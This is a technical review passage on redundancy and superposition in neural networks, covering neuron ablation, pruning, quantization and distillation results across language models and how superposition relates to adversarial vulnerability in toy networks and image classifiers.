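The degree of concentration seems to vary even between models of the same size. In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) studied two image-describing models with about 7 billion parameters each. Removing five neurons from the same type of component was enough to destroy LLaVA-1.5, whichever of ten kinds of object was in the picture. For InstructBLIP, it took between 1,200 and 10,600 neurons. Some of this difference could come from the search, because Lu and colleagues ranked neurons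 by activation alone in LLaVA-1.5 but also used the loss gradient in InstructBLIP. All such counts are upper limits, since a better ranking might find a smaller set.

Importance is similarly concentrated in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* identifies a very small group of experts that are crucial to the whole model's processing.

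### Why random damage can be harmless and chosen damage fatal

When Qin and colleagues removed up to 1,000 random neurons from three models with about 70 billion parameters, perplexity rose only gradually. The same models collapsed after losing three to seven chosen neurons. Both results are possible because some neurons matter far more than others. *Cherry on Top* (Cui and Wang, 2024) found the same pattern in individual weights across model families and sizes, where a small subset has a disproportionately large influence and the vast majority have very little.

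Random removals mostly hit the unimportant majority. Suppose a model has a million neurons and collapses only if it loses a particular four. If someone removes 1,000 at random, the chance of hitting any one of the four is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of hitting all four is about

$$\left(\frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)^4 = 10^{-12}$$

An attacker who knows which parts to target needs to remove only four. With the same spare capacity, the model is extremely vulnerable to these targeted removals but extremely safe against removals made without that knowledge.

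Removing more neurons makes it more likely that all four are lost. Removing half of the neurons at random would remove all four about 6% of the time. If the model depended on one neuron instead of four, the same removal would include that neuron half the time. An average over a few small random removals can therefore miss a weakness that appears when more neurons are removed.

This also limits the earlier calculation that a wide layer could lose half of its neurons with little extra interference, because the calculation treated all neurons as about equally important. That may be true of most neurons in a real layer, but not of one that every later layer depends on. LLaDA's dominant dimension is another exception, since removing it reduced the model's maths score to zero.

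Extra width can make a model more tolerant of random neuron removal without protecting it from the removal of critical neurons, because adding ordinary neurons doesn't create spares for the critical ones. In Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, far larger models had about as few critical neurons as small ones, which fits this explanation. Qin and colleagues tried random removal only in the three largest models, so their results don't show whether small models tolerate it less well. A fair test would remove the same share of neurons at every size, since 1,000 neurons are a much larger part of a small model than of a large one.

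## Pruning, quantization and distillation as tests of redundancy

Developers compress models to make them cheaper to run. Pruning sets some weights to zero or deletes whole neurons, heads or layers. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, so it can take fewer possible values. Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. If a compressed model scores as well as the original, people often conclude that whatever it lost was redundant.

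A part of a network is redundant only if other parts could supply the same information or function. An unchanged benchmark score after compression isn't enough to show this, because the lost part may have done nothing, or the benchmark may not have tested what it did.

Quantization is an even less direct test, because it rounds weights instead of removing them. Suppose n neurons each pass a feature to the next layer with weight w, and rounding changes each weight by a random error of typical size δ. The signals add up to nw, but the errors partly cancel, adding up to only about √n·δ. The relative error is δ/(w√n), so spreading a feature over 64 neurons instead of four cuts the relative error to a quarter. Each neuron can carry other features too, so none has to be a copy of another. A model may therefore tolerate quantization because it spreads each feature over many neurons rather than because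 it has spare neurons.

### Attention heads that seemed unnecessary

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews two 2019 studies that helped give transformers their reputation for redundancy. Michel and colleagues switched off BERT's 144 attention heads one at a time and found that most contributed little. Voita and colleagues gave each head an adjustable mask and penalised the model for using many heads, so that training selected the important ones. Both groups concluded that a model could lose most of its heads without a catastrophic drop in performance.

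Removing heads one at a time doesn't show which ones can be removed together, because one head can compensate for another. Learned masks avoid this problem, but the model can adapt while it loses heads. The masks therefore show how few heads the model needs after adapting, which may be fewer than it needed before.

Whether a head looks redundant also depends on the test inputs. Voita and colleagues found that heads attending to neighbouring words were among the least important, while heads for rare words were essential for unusual inputs. A benchmark with few unusual inputs would make the rare-word heads look redundant.

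An overall score can even rank two damaged models in the wrong order. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, pruned GPT-2 small and tested it on choosing between two names. Removing the 30% of neurons with the smallest input weights left every attention head in place, but accuracy fell from 94.8% to 17.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Heads that normally copy the right name attended to the wrong one instead. One of these heads gave 65% of its attention to the wrong name and 5% to the right one.

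Removing 30% of the heads at random did less harm to this task, leaving accuracy at 36.4%, but raised perplexity more (to 140, against 75). Perplexity was 11.5 before pruning, so the increase reflected serious damage in both models, but it didn't indicate which had lost more of this ability.

### Compression tolerance by model size

In *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (October 2026), Cheng, Wu and colleagues compared models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They compressed each model without retraining it and measured its loss, in nats, on reference answers to maths problems, programming tasks and questions that require several facts. An increase of 1 nat means that the probabilities of the correct tokens fall by a factor of about 2.7 on average.

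For pruning, they set the smallest weights to zero, using one cut-off for the whole model. For 4-bit quantization, they rounded each weight to one of 15 evenly spaced values. The table gives the increase in loss on maths for some of the models:

| Model (parameters) | 30% of weights pruned | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million | 3.49 | 1.99 | 26.15 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 1.31 | 0.95 | 15.33 |
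| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.83 | 0.72 | 21.73 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0.68 | 0.40 | 20.19 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 4.04 | 0.33 | 18.46 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.49 | 0.56 | 8.83 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.06 | 0.09 | 9.30 |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 0.03 | 0.16 | 4.70 |
| OLMo 3, 32 billion | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| Muse, 30 billion | 0.17 | 1.58 | 11.14 |

Cheng and colleagues summarise the 4-bit results as an increase of one to two nats for small models and a few tenths of a nat for large ones. The increase did shrink with each larger model in the Gemma 3 family, but this pattern is much weaker across families. The increase for Muse, which has 30 billion parameters, was almost three times that for the smallest Qwen3 model.

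The differences also appear only in a narrow range of precision. No model's loss changed by more than 0.01 nats at 8 or 6 bits, and 12 of the 14 models collapsed at 3 bits. Models of every size store their weights more precisely than these tests require, but this is weak evidence of how many copies of a feature they hold.

Pruning results also break the trend within a single model family. Removing 30% of the weights harmed the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 far less than the 27-billion-parameter version. At 50%, the 4-billion-parameter version did better than either, although its loss still rose by 7 nats.

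The 27-billion-parameter model may have failed because the pruning method was crude. Cheng and colleagues also tried Wanda, which ranks each weight by its size multiplied by the typical strength of its input, and they left the token vectors unpruned. On the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, pruning 30% of the weights with Wanda raised the loss on maths by 0.04 nats, compared with 0.83 for the cruder method. They didn't test Wanda on the 27-billion-parameter model, so it could have failed because some of its small weights are essential rather than because it has little redundancy.

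### Claims that larger models have more to spare

Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty (2025), in *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models*, pruned ten models with 1.3 to 30 billion parameters and fitted their scores with the formula

$$S = S_0 P(1-r)^\alpha$$

Here S₀ is the score before pruning, r is the share of the model removed, P is a correction factor, and α sets how fast the score falls. Models such as OPT-30B stayed competitive until they had lost 30–40% of their parameters, while the scores of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and Phi-3-mini dropped sharply before 20%. Sengupta and colleagues attribute this to greater redundancy in large models. But size isn't the only difference, since these two small models are newer than OPT and were trained on far more text per parameter.

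They also report that reasoning survives pruning much better than question answering, with an α of 0.22 against 2.42. Much of that gap may come from the scoring. The five reasoning tests are multiple choice, and guessing would score about 35% on average. For a model that has lost 90% of its parameters, the formula with P = 0.95 predicts 57% of the original score. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters started at 64%, so its predicted score is 37%, about what guessing would achieve. The question-answering test requires a written answer, so guessing scores close to zero.

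Lan, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Reduced Matrix Multiplication*, make the most direct claim that redundancy grows with scale, based on Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. For each input, their method keeps only the dimensions with the strongest activations in a matrix multiplication and skips the rest. In the main experiments they apply it to the attention layers. Their perplexity results on Wikipedia text support the claim for some models and contradict it for the largest one:

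| Model (parameters) | All dimensions | 80% kept | 50% kept | Ratio, 50% to all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 20.0 | 22.8 | 151.6 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 15.9 | 17.0 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 13.4 | 15.2 | 32.7 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 7.2 | 8.4 | 167.8 | 23 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 14.0 | 15.4 | 18.5 | 1.3 |

With half of the dimensions, the 70-billion-parameter Llama predicts text worse than the 1-billion-parameter one does.

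Choosing dimensions separately for each input also makes this a poor test of redundancy. A dimension that is barely active on one text may be essential on another, so tolerance partly reflects how sparse the activations are. Lan and colleagues ran a stricter version on a summarisation task. They chose the dimensions while the model processed the article and kept them fixed while it generated the summary. With half of the dimensions, the 8-billion-parameter model kept 75% of its original score for word overlap with a reference summary, the 3-billion-parameter model 54%, and the 1-billion-parameter model 13%. These results are better evidence for the trend, at least up to 8 billion parameters.

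None of these models worked well after losing a random selection of dimensions. When Lan and colleagues dropped a random 20% at each step, the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 37.4 to 6.9. But finished text embeddings can lose a random half of their dimensions with little effect. Removing dimensions inside a model does more damage because each layer passes its errors to the next.

### Does longer training use up the spare capacity?

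If spare capacity makes a model tolerant of compression, training on more text should reduce that tolerance. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) reports this pattern. The damage from quantization grew with the amount of training data at every model size, and it was smaller in larger models trained on the same amount of data. The paper suggests that longer training packs more information into the weights, so rounding them destroys more.

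*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) fits a power law to the damage quantization does to Pythia models saved at different points in training. The damage grew in proportion to the number of training tokens raised to the power 0.53, so doubling the training data increased it by about 45%.

Every comparison by size is complicated because the larger Pythia models had far fewer training tokens per parameter than the smaller ones. They might tolerate quantization because they are less thoroughly trained for their size.

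*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) disputes that training on more tokens causes larger quantization errors. Developers usually lower the learning rate as training goes on, so later versions of a model have both seen more tokens and been trained at a lower rate. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained a 160-million-parameter model on up to 100 billion tokens at a steady learning rate, and lowered the rate at several points. The error from 4-bit quantization jumped whenever the rate fell, and ended up about the same whether the model had seen 12 billion tokens or 100 billion.

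The experiment changes one thing at a time, which the Pythia comparison can't do. However, the model is small enough that 12 billion tokens is already 75 per parameter, so it may have had little spare capacity even at the first of those points. The result shows that the learning rate has a large effect, but training data may also have an effect in models trained on much less text for their size.

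### What happens to the features

Compression can alter a model's features without changing its perplexity. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) ran the same text through original and quantized models, applied the same sparse autoencoder (SAE) to both, and correlated each feature's activations before and after quantization. Duan counted a feature as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9. If rounding adds independent noise, the noise variance is about 23% of the feature's original variance at a correlation of 0.9, and 300% at a correlation of 0.5.

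At 7 bits, 18.7% of the active features in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 fell below the threshold, even though perplexity improved by 5.6%. That improvement is suspect because the original model was probably not processing the text normally. Its perplexity was 459 on short blocks of text and 46 with more context, compared with 17.7 for a smaller Llama model in another study on the same text collection.

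Quantization to 6 bits had no measurable effect on the loss of any model in the panel by Cheng and colleagues. Duan's test used almost the same rounding method, yet only 51% of Gemma 2's active features survived at 6 bits. Although the two studies used different models, together they suggest that many features can become noisier while the output stays about as good.

That noise may not matter to the model, because the next layer may remove small errors, as the ReLU did in the toy networks. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) describes a test in which researchers restore selected features to their full-precision values inside a model with quantized activations and leave everything else alone. They compare the result with leaving the features as they are or setting them to zero. If restoring a feature improves the model's predictions, the damage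 to that feature mattered.

They also made each SAE eight times as wide as the model's activation vector, which removes one obstacle to comparing Pythia models of different sizes. But the SAEs reconstructed the larger models' activations less accurately, so the comparison still isn't completely fair.

Duan's results suggest that quantization may affect small and large models differently. At 4 bits, perplexity rose by 371% in the 70-million-parameter Pythia and by 46% in the larger Gemma. But 55% of Gemma's features had a correlation below 0.5, against 38% of Pythia's. Gemma lost less predictive ability despite more damage to its features, as one would expect if several features carried overlapping information. This is weak evidence because it comes from only two models, from different families and with different SAEs.

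### Why frequent features may be more fragile

In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) found that rare features survived pruning better than frequent ones, although rare features share dimensions in the toy networks and so might be expected to disappear first. They trained new SAEs on pruned models and looked for features whose directions matched those in the original. After pruning 30% of the weights in a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, they could match 76% of the rarest fifth of features but only 15% of the most frequent fifth. They suggest that frequent features depend on weights that many features share, so almost any pruning affects them.

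Some of these matches may be artifacts of how the SAEs were initialized. Two SAEs trained on the same model from different random starting points shared only 1–4% of their features by this measure, while SAEs trained on an original and a lightly pruned model shared 50–80%. The higher overlap between different models is hard to explain unless their SAEs started from the same random directions. Training updates units for rare features less often, so some rare features may match only because they stayed close to their starting directions in both SAEs.

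Duan's test avoids this weakness by using the same SAE for both models, and frequent features were again more vulnerable. A feature's peak activation was the strongest single predictor of survival. In Gemma 2 at 6 bits, 92% of features in the top quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter. Pruning and quantization damaged features in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.98), so weakly activating features seem to be fragile whichever method is used. However, Duan left out features active on fewer than one token in 1,000, which are the most likely to be in superposition.

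A feature that survives pruning isn't necessarily important. Borobia and colleagues found that switching off the 100 features that pruning preserved best changed the original model's output about as much as switching off the 100 it preserved worst.

### Why pruned models classify well but write badly

The most misleading scores come from tests that only ask a model to choose between given answers. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, removed eight attention layers or eight feed-forward layers from Mistral-7B:

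| Test | Full model | Without 8 attention layers | Without 8 feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, average of five | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| Written answers, average of five | 22.3 | 13.2 | 0.8 |
| School maths problems (one of the five written tests) | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |

The written answers show that the eight attention layers weren't completely redundant, although they look that way on multiple choice alone. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, could still do a simple sum about sales in April and May after four attention layers were removed, but with eight removed it answered in strings of random characters.

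He and colleagues traced the difference to the last step of prediction. They replaced one layer at a time with its pruned version and found that in most layers the activation vector barely changed direction. The logits also barely changed direction, but the probabilities calculated from them changed much more.

Pruning can change the odds between tokens substantially while barely changing the direction of the logit vector. Suppose it shifts the vector perpendicular to its original direction by a tenth of its length. The cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is still 0.995. But if a typical logit is around 10, each one has moved by about 1, and a change of 1 in the gap between two tokens' logits changes their odds by a factor of 2.7.

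To answer a multiple-choice question, a model only has to rank a few options once. To write text, it has to choose among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and each mistake becomes part of the input for later steps. If a single unsuitable token ruins an answer, a model that chooses one every 1,000 steps on average completes 82% of 200-token answers, while a model that chooses one every 100 steps completes only 13%. A pruned model can therefore retain most of its information at each step and still fail to write a usable answer.

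Feed-forward layers seem harder to do without than attention layers, but the table makes the difference look larger than it is, because the eight feed-forward layers contain about 1.4 billion parameters and the eight attention layers about 0.3 billion. Lan and colleagues compared the two more evenly by cutting the same share of dimensions from each. When they kept 70% of the attention dimensions, the 8-billion-parameter Llama's score on a set of science questions fell by 3.5 points. When they kept 70% of the dimensions in the whole feed-forward block, it fell by 18.8 points. Findings about redundant attention heads thus may not apply to the feed-forward neurons that researchers usually probe for concepts.

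### What a distilled model keeps

Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one, so comparing the two shows directly what is lost when a model has less capacity. The best-studied distilled model is DistilGPT-2, which has the same width as GPT-2 small but six layers instead of twelve. In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) tested both models on two tasks for which researchers had already identified GPT-2 small's circuits, the sets of components that perform each task.

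Accuracy on the names task fell from 94.8% in the teacher to 35.2% in the student, which usually ranked the wrong name higher. Faumi and Sumanathilaka found no head in the student that performed the function of the teacher's name-mover heads. They suggest, but have not tested, that the student favours whichever name occurs more often.

The student kept most of its ability on the second task, which is to complete prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number greater than 32. Accuracy fell from 94.0% to 87.3%. A head in the student's layer 4 had almost the same attention pattern as the teacher's main comparison head in layer 9, with a correlation of 0.945.

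Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe this as the student moving the mechanism into a shallower network. A simpler explanation is that the student inherited the head, since its layers started as copies of every other teacher layer and the two heads have the same number within their layers. The names circuit works in several stages, so dropping half of the layers is more likely to break it than to break a shorter circuit. On this reading, the contrast is better evidence about depth than about superposition, particularly since the width didn't change.

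Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, tested whether students depend on fewer components than their teachers. They had GPT-2 small and its student, DistilGPT-2, continue a series of numbers scattered through a text. They counted a head or feed-forward block as part of the circuit if removing it cut the model's margin for the right answer by at least 20%. The student left out some of the teacher's functions, such as a head that detects repeated items. It combined others in a single component and relied more heavily on those that remained. They saw similar changes in BERT and its student, and in an 8-billion-parameter Llama and its 4-billion-parameter student.

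Fewer backups would produce this pattern, but so would two simpler causes. The student has half as many heads, so each does a larger share of the computation. Its margin was also lower to begin with, 3.75 logits against 6.12, so a component that contributes 1 logit accounts for 27% of the student's margin and 16% of the teacher's. Haskins and Adams show that small students have less protection against losing an important component. Testing whether distillation itself is responsible would require comparing the student with a model of the same size and shape trained without a teacher.

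### Less damage or better repair?

Larger models often lose less when developers compress them, yet Gupta and colleagues found that larger Pythia models repaired less of a matched loss. The two results don't conflict, because they measure different things. If compression removes an amount D of the signal for the right answer, and the remaining parts make up a share c of it, then

$$\text{harm} = D(1-c)$$

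Compression studies measure the harm. Gupta and colleagues held D fixed and measured the part that remained. A larger model can have a lower c and still be harmed less if D is small enough.

In their experiment with 4-bit attention heads, the smallest Pythia model failed to offset 55% of the loss, and the largest failed to offset 91%. The larger model therefore suffers less harm only if its direct damage is below 0.55/0.91, or 60%, of the smaller one's. In the panel by Cheng and colleagues, 4-bit storage raised the largest Gemma 3 model's loss on maths by a sixth as much as the smallest one's. If the Pythia shares applied to Gemma, the direct damage in the large model would have been about a tenth of that in the small one. The models, tasks and units differ, so this ratio is an illustration, not an estimate, but it is not implausible.

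The smaller direct damage could come from features spread over more neurons, from duplicates, or from capacity that training never filled. Measuring the harm alone can't distinguish these explanations, so tolerance of compression is weak evidence that a large model keeps backups. A better test would quantize models of several sizes to the same precision and measure D and c separately in each. The compensation might be lower than in Gupta and colleagues' tests, because compressing a whole model also damages the backups.

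The formula also explains how a model can be robust to quantization but fragile under pruning. The largest Gemma 3 model had the smallest loss in its family at 4 bits and the greatest at 30% pruning. Rounding changes almost every weight slightly, and a wide network can average out many of these small errors. Pruning removes some weights entirely, and if a few of those are essential, D becomes large even if the rest of the model has plenty of spare capacity.

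## Superposition and vulnerability to adversarial inputs

Unlike pruning and quantization, which damage a network's weights, an adversarial attack changes only its input. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a network gets it wrong, although a person would still give the original answer. For instance, tiny changes to the pixels of a truck photograph can make an image classifier label it a car. Superposition may explain this vulnerability, and if so, the vulnerability would depend on the network's width.

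### How small changes add up

Interference usually stays small because few features are active at once and their overlaps partly cancel. An attacker can choose changes that don't cancel.

Suppose a layer of width 100 stores 2,500 features, and the others overlap with one target feature by either +0.1 or −0.1, which is typical of random directions at this width. An attacker changes each of the others by 0.002, raising those with a positive overlap and lowering those with a negative one. Each change moves the target's reading by only 0.0002, but all the changes push it in the same direction, so it rises by 0.5, enough to reach a threshold of 0.5 and make the network detect a feature that isn't there. Changes of the same size with random signs would typically move the reading by only 0.01.

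The usual measure of an attack's size is the square root of the sum of its squared changes, which is 0.1 here. An attack of that size on the target feature alone would move the feature's reading by only 0.1, so superposition makes the attack five times as effective.

If all the directions have length 1, the most that an attack of size ε can move the reading of feature i is

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_j \langle w_i, w_j\rangle^2} = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{C_i}}$$

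where C_i is the feature's capacity, as Scherlis and colleagues defined it for toy networks. When d features are spread evenly over m dimensions, each has a capacity of m/d, and the largest shift is ε√(d/m). With 50,000 features, moving a reading by 1/2 takes an attack of size 0.05 at width 512 and 0.14 at width 4,096. But if the number of features grows in proportion to the width, the extra width gives no protection.

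This calculation assumes that the attacker can set every feature separately. An attacker who can only change pixels or words affects many features at once and may not be able to produce the ideal combination. However, Gorton and Lewis (2025) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that false activations in one layer become inputs to the next, so the errors can build up.

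### Vulnerability in toy networks

Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on their toy network, using sparser features to produce more superposition. With attacks limited to a tenth of the average input's size, vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. This may be because, ignoring the ReLU, the squared error that an attack can add to one reading is about ε²d/m, which is proportional to features per dimension.

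They calculated each attack from the weights, because searching for one by following the gradient works poorly when most of the ReLUs output zero. Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions. For attacks calculated from the weights, they found a correlation of about 0.99 between vulnerability and features per dimension. For their main attack, which adds a little noise before following the gradient, vulnerability also rose overall but dipped sharply when the features formed antipodal pairs. They conjecture that some arrangements of features are harder to attack than others with the same amount of superposition.

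*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) gives an example of how the arrangement of class directions can affect which inputs are useful to an attacker. Suppose a classifier reads three classes from two dimensions, and the first two have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). To turn the first class into the second, an attacker needs to push the activation vector along (−1, 1). If the third class has the direction (0.71, 0.71), its dot product with that push is zero, so changing the third class's inputs doesn't help. If its direction is (0.71, −0.71), the dot product is −1.41, so lowering those inputs helps a great deal.

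Changing sparsity also changes the inputs under attack, which makes the first two experiments harder to interpret. Stevinson and colleagues instead varied the number of classes and the width. Their toy classifier receives several pieces of evidence for each of k classes, compresses them into m numbers, and must name the class with the most total evidence. The researchers could therefore recompute the right answer after each attack, and counted an attack as successful only if that answer hadn't changed.

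For this network they derived the best attack from class a to class b:

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_b - w_a)$$

The matrix W_e compresses the input, and w_a and w_b are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. An input change δ alters the gap between the two class scores by its dot product with the vector on the right. For a fixed size of δ, this effect is largest when δ is parallel to that vector. Attacks found by gradient search closely matched this predicted direction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with about zero for random changes.

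When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, the network learned perpendicular directions and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. The table shows the percentage of inputs that networks classified correctly under attack as the classes became more crowded:

| Width of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
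| 5 dimensions | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

The values for one class per dimension are below 100% probably because some changes altered the right answer too, or because the network was already wrong. The other columns show a large benefit from width. Accuracy under attack was 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions and 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions.

This is strong evidence that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but weaker evidence about how to protect a network that has to store more features than it has dimensions. Shi and colleagues note that the test with perpendicular directions changes the width relative to the number of classes, which removes the need for superposition.

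### Why robust training removes features

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the network also trains on attacked inputs paired with the right answers. In the toy networks of Gorton and Lewis, this lowered the number of features per dimension, and networks trained without it had about twice as much interference between features on average. Elhage and colleagues had seen a similar reduction, but eliminating superposition required training on attacks 80% as large as the input.

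A network could reduce superposition by spreading the same features further apart or by dropping some of them. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, August 2026) found that toy networks drop features. Elimadi used the same 100 features and 20 dimensions, but multiplied the values of 30 features by 6 to make them strong and the values of the other 70 by 0.2 to make them weak. The weak features stand in for what Ilyas and colleagues (2019) called non-robust features, which are patterns that help a classifier on ordinary inputs but that small changes can easily disrupt.

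After adversarial training, the network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity. With ordinary training, it kept all 100 features at the two sparsest levels. This is consistent with Gorton and Lewis's conclusion that robust training reduces superposition, and here the reduction came from discarding information.

The size of the attacks makes this result less surprising. Each attack was a tenth of the average input's size, which comes to roughly 1 because the strong features are so large, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. An attack could therefore overwhelm any weak feature, so the network would gain little by keeping it. Elimadi also chose the four sparsity levels because adversarial training made the network drop more features at those levels. The experiment shows how robust training can reduce superposition, but it doesn't vary the network's width, so it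 can't show whether a wider network would also drop the weak features.

### Attacks on trained image classifiers

Researchers don't know the features of a real image classifier, so they have to measure superposition indirectly. Stevinson and colleagues used the output layer, where each class has a known direction. They trained vision transformers with a narrow layer inserted just before the output. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, widening that layer from two dimensions to ten reduced the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12.

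They then compared these overlaps with how attacks affected classes other than the original and the target. When an attack turned a truck into a car, for example, it also pushed the image away from "horse" and towards "ship". The overlaps predicted these side effects well with two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89), but the correlation fell to 0.16 with ten.

However, the wider layer hardly made the classifier more robust:

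| Dimensions before the output (CIFAR-10) | Correct, original images (%) | Correct, attacked images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 78.2 | 12.9 |
| 5 | 87.5 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 89.1 | 13.8 |

Stevinson and colleagues argue from these results that the vulnerability isn't just a side effect of low capacity, because accuracy on images with ordinary noise and blur improved with width. But the table also shows that, under attack, the classifier got about 20% of its originally correct images right with two dimensions and only about 15% with ten, even though ten dimensions produced much less overlap. This is evidence against the view that overlap in the output layer causes most of the vulnerability. Interference in that layer seems to affect the direction of an attack more than whether it succeeds. Interference in earlier layers could still matter, but this experiment didn't measure it.

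A network can also have crowded output directions without a narrow layer. When Stevinson and colleagues removed the narrow layer and increased weight decay, the number of directions that accounted for 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between overlaps and side effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Doimo and colleagues also found that weight decay was one of the conditions for duplicate neurons in their classifiers. A network could therefore have many spare neurons, and so tolerate internal damage, while its classes remain crowded into a few directions.

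Gorton and Lewis studied earlier layers of the image classifier ResNet18, using versions that other researchers had trained against attacks of different strengths. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on each version and found that, with the same number of active units, the SAEs reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, since an SAE should make larger errors when it has more overlapping features to separate.

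They say they can't think of another explanation, but Shi and colleagues object that nobody has tested for confounds. The robust networks' activations may vary in fewer ways, which would make them easier to reconstruct even if no features overlapped. One could check this by compressing the activations with a method that doesn't look for overlapping features. If the robust networks' activations were still easier to compress by the same margin, the SAE errors would be weak evidence about superposition.

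Gorton and Lewis also found that attacked images activated more SAE units. In the last stage of the network, a strong attack raised the average number of active units from 126 to 351, as one would expect if the attack works by slightly activating many features. A weaker, one-step attack raised it only to 128. Unusual images might also activate extra units because the SAE's training data contained nothing like them.

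### Counting effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate the number of features from how evenly a network's activity is spread over SAE units. They add up each unit's activation over a sample of inputs and divide by the total for all units, which gives its share p_i. The effective number of features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

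$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

This is the same formula as Jha and Reagen's soft rank, applied to SAE units instead of directions of variation. If four units have equal shares of the activity, F is 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives effective features per neuron, and Bereska and colleagues count a value above 1 as superposition. In 100 toy networks with known features, the SAE estimates correlated at 0.94 with a reference value calculated from the weights.

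Bereska and colleagues then trained image classifiers against attacks of increasing strength. The effect on F depended on the difficulty of the task and the size of the network. F rose to as much as twice its original value when there were only two classes to tell apart, but fell by up to 60% when there were ten, so robustness does not always require less superposition.

Adversarial training caused networks with a single hidden layer of eight neurons to lose features on every task, while those with 512 neurons gained features even with ten classes. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it barely changed the number of features at a quarter of the standard width but increased it greatly at double width. This trend is steep but based on only four widths. At standard width, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while some late layers gained up to four times as many.

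They describe these outcomes as two regimes. Under abundance, a network has spare capacity and adds features that help it resist attacks, while under scarcity it has to drop features. Elimadi's toy network, with five times as many features as dimensions, fits the scarcity regime. The robust ResNet18 models that Gorton and Lewis studied may fit it too, because they had to distinguish 1,000 classes of photograph rather than ten. Someone who studied robust training only in small networks could therefore wrongly conclude that it always removes features.

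Bereska and colleagues see this as contradicting the simple hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability. It does contradict the prediction that robust training always reduces the number of features. But more features don't necessarily mean more interference, since a wide layer with fewer features than neurons can add features in perpendicular directions. They report changes relative to each network's starting value, which alone don't show whether the features came to outnumber the neurons. The trends also combine results from original and attacked images. If attacks activate more SAE units, as Gorton and Lewis found, part of the increase could come from the images rather than the network.

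On three-class tasks, training against moderate attacks often increased the count while training against strong ones reduced it, a pattern that remains unexplained. Bereska and colleagues recommend using their measure only for comparisons, because the count depends on how the SAE is built. They don't claim to have shown that changes in superposition cause changes in robustness.

### Does a wider network resist attacks?

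If superposition were the main source of vulnerability to adversarial inputs and wider networks had less of it, increasing width alone should make networks more robust. The evidence on whether it does is mixed.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, trained image classifiers of different widths to resist attacks. They counted an answer as robust if it was right for the original image and stayed the same under attack. Wider networks were right more often, but their answers changed more easily. A network five times the basic width was slightly more robust overall than one ten times that width. Wider networks needed a stronger training penalty for changing their answers, so reusing a small network's penalty could make a large network look less robust than it could be.

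*The Price of Robustness* (2026) reports a more favourable effect of width, with wider simple networks generally making more stable predictions on two image datasets. In eight-layer networks trained on handwritten digits, stability at first fell as width increased, but the narrow networks had trained for up to seven passes through the data and the widest for only two. With equal training, stability rose with width throughout. The amount and kind of training can therefore hide or reverse an effect of width.

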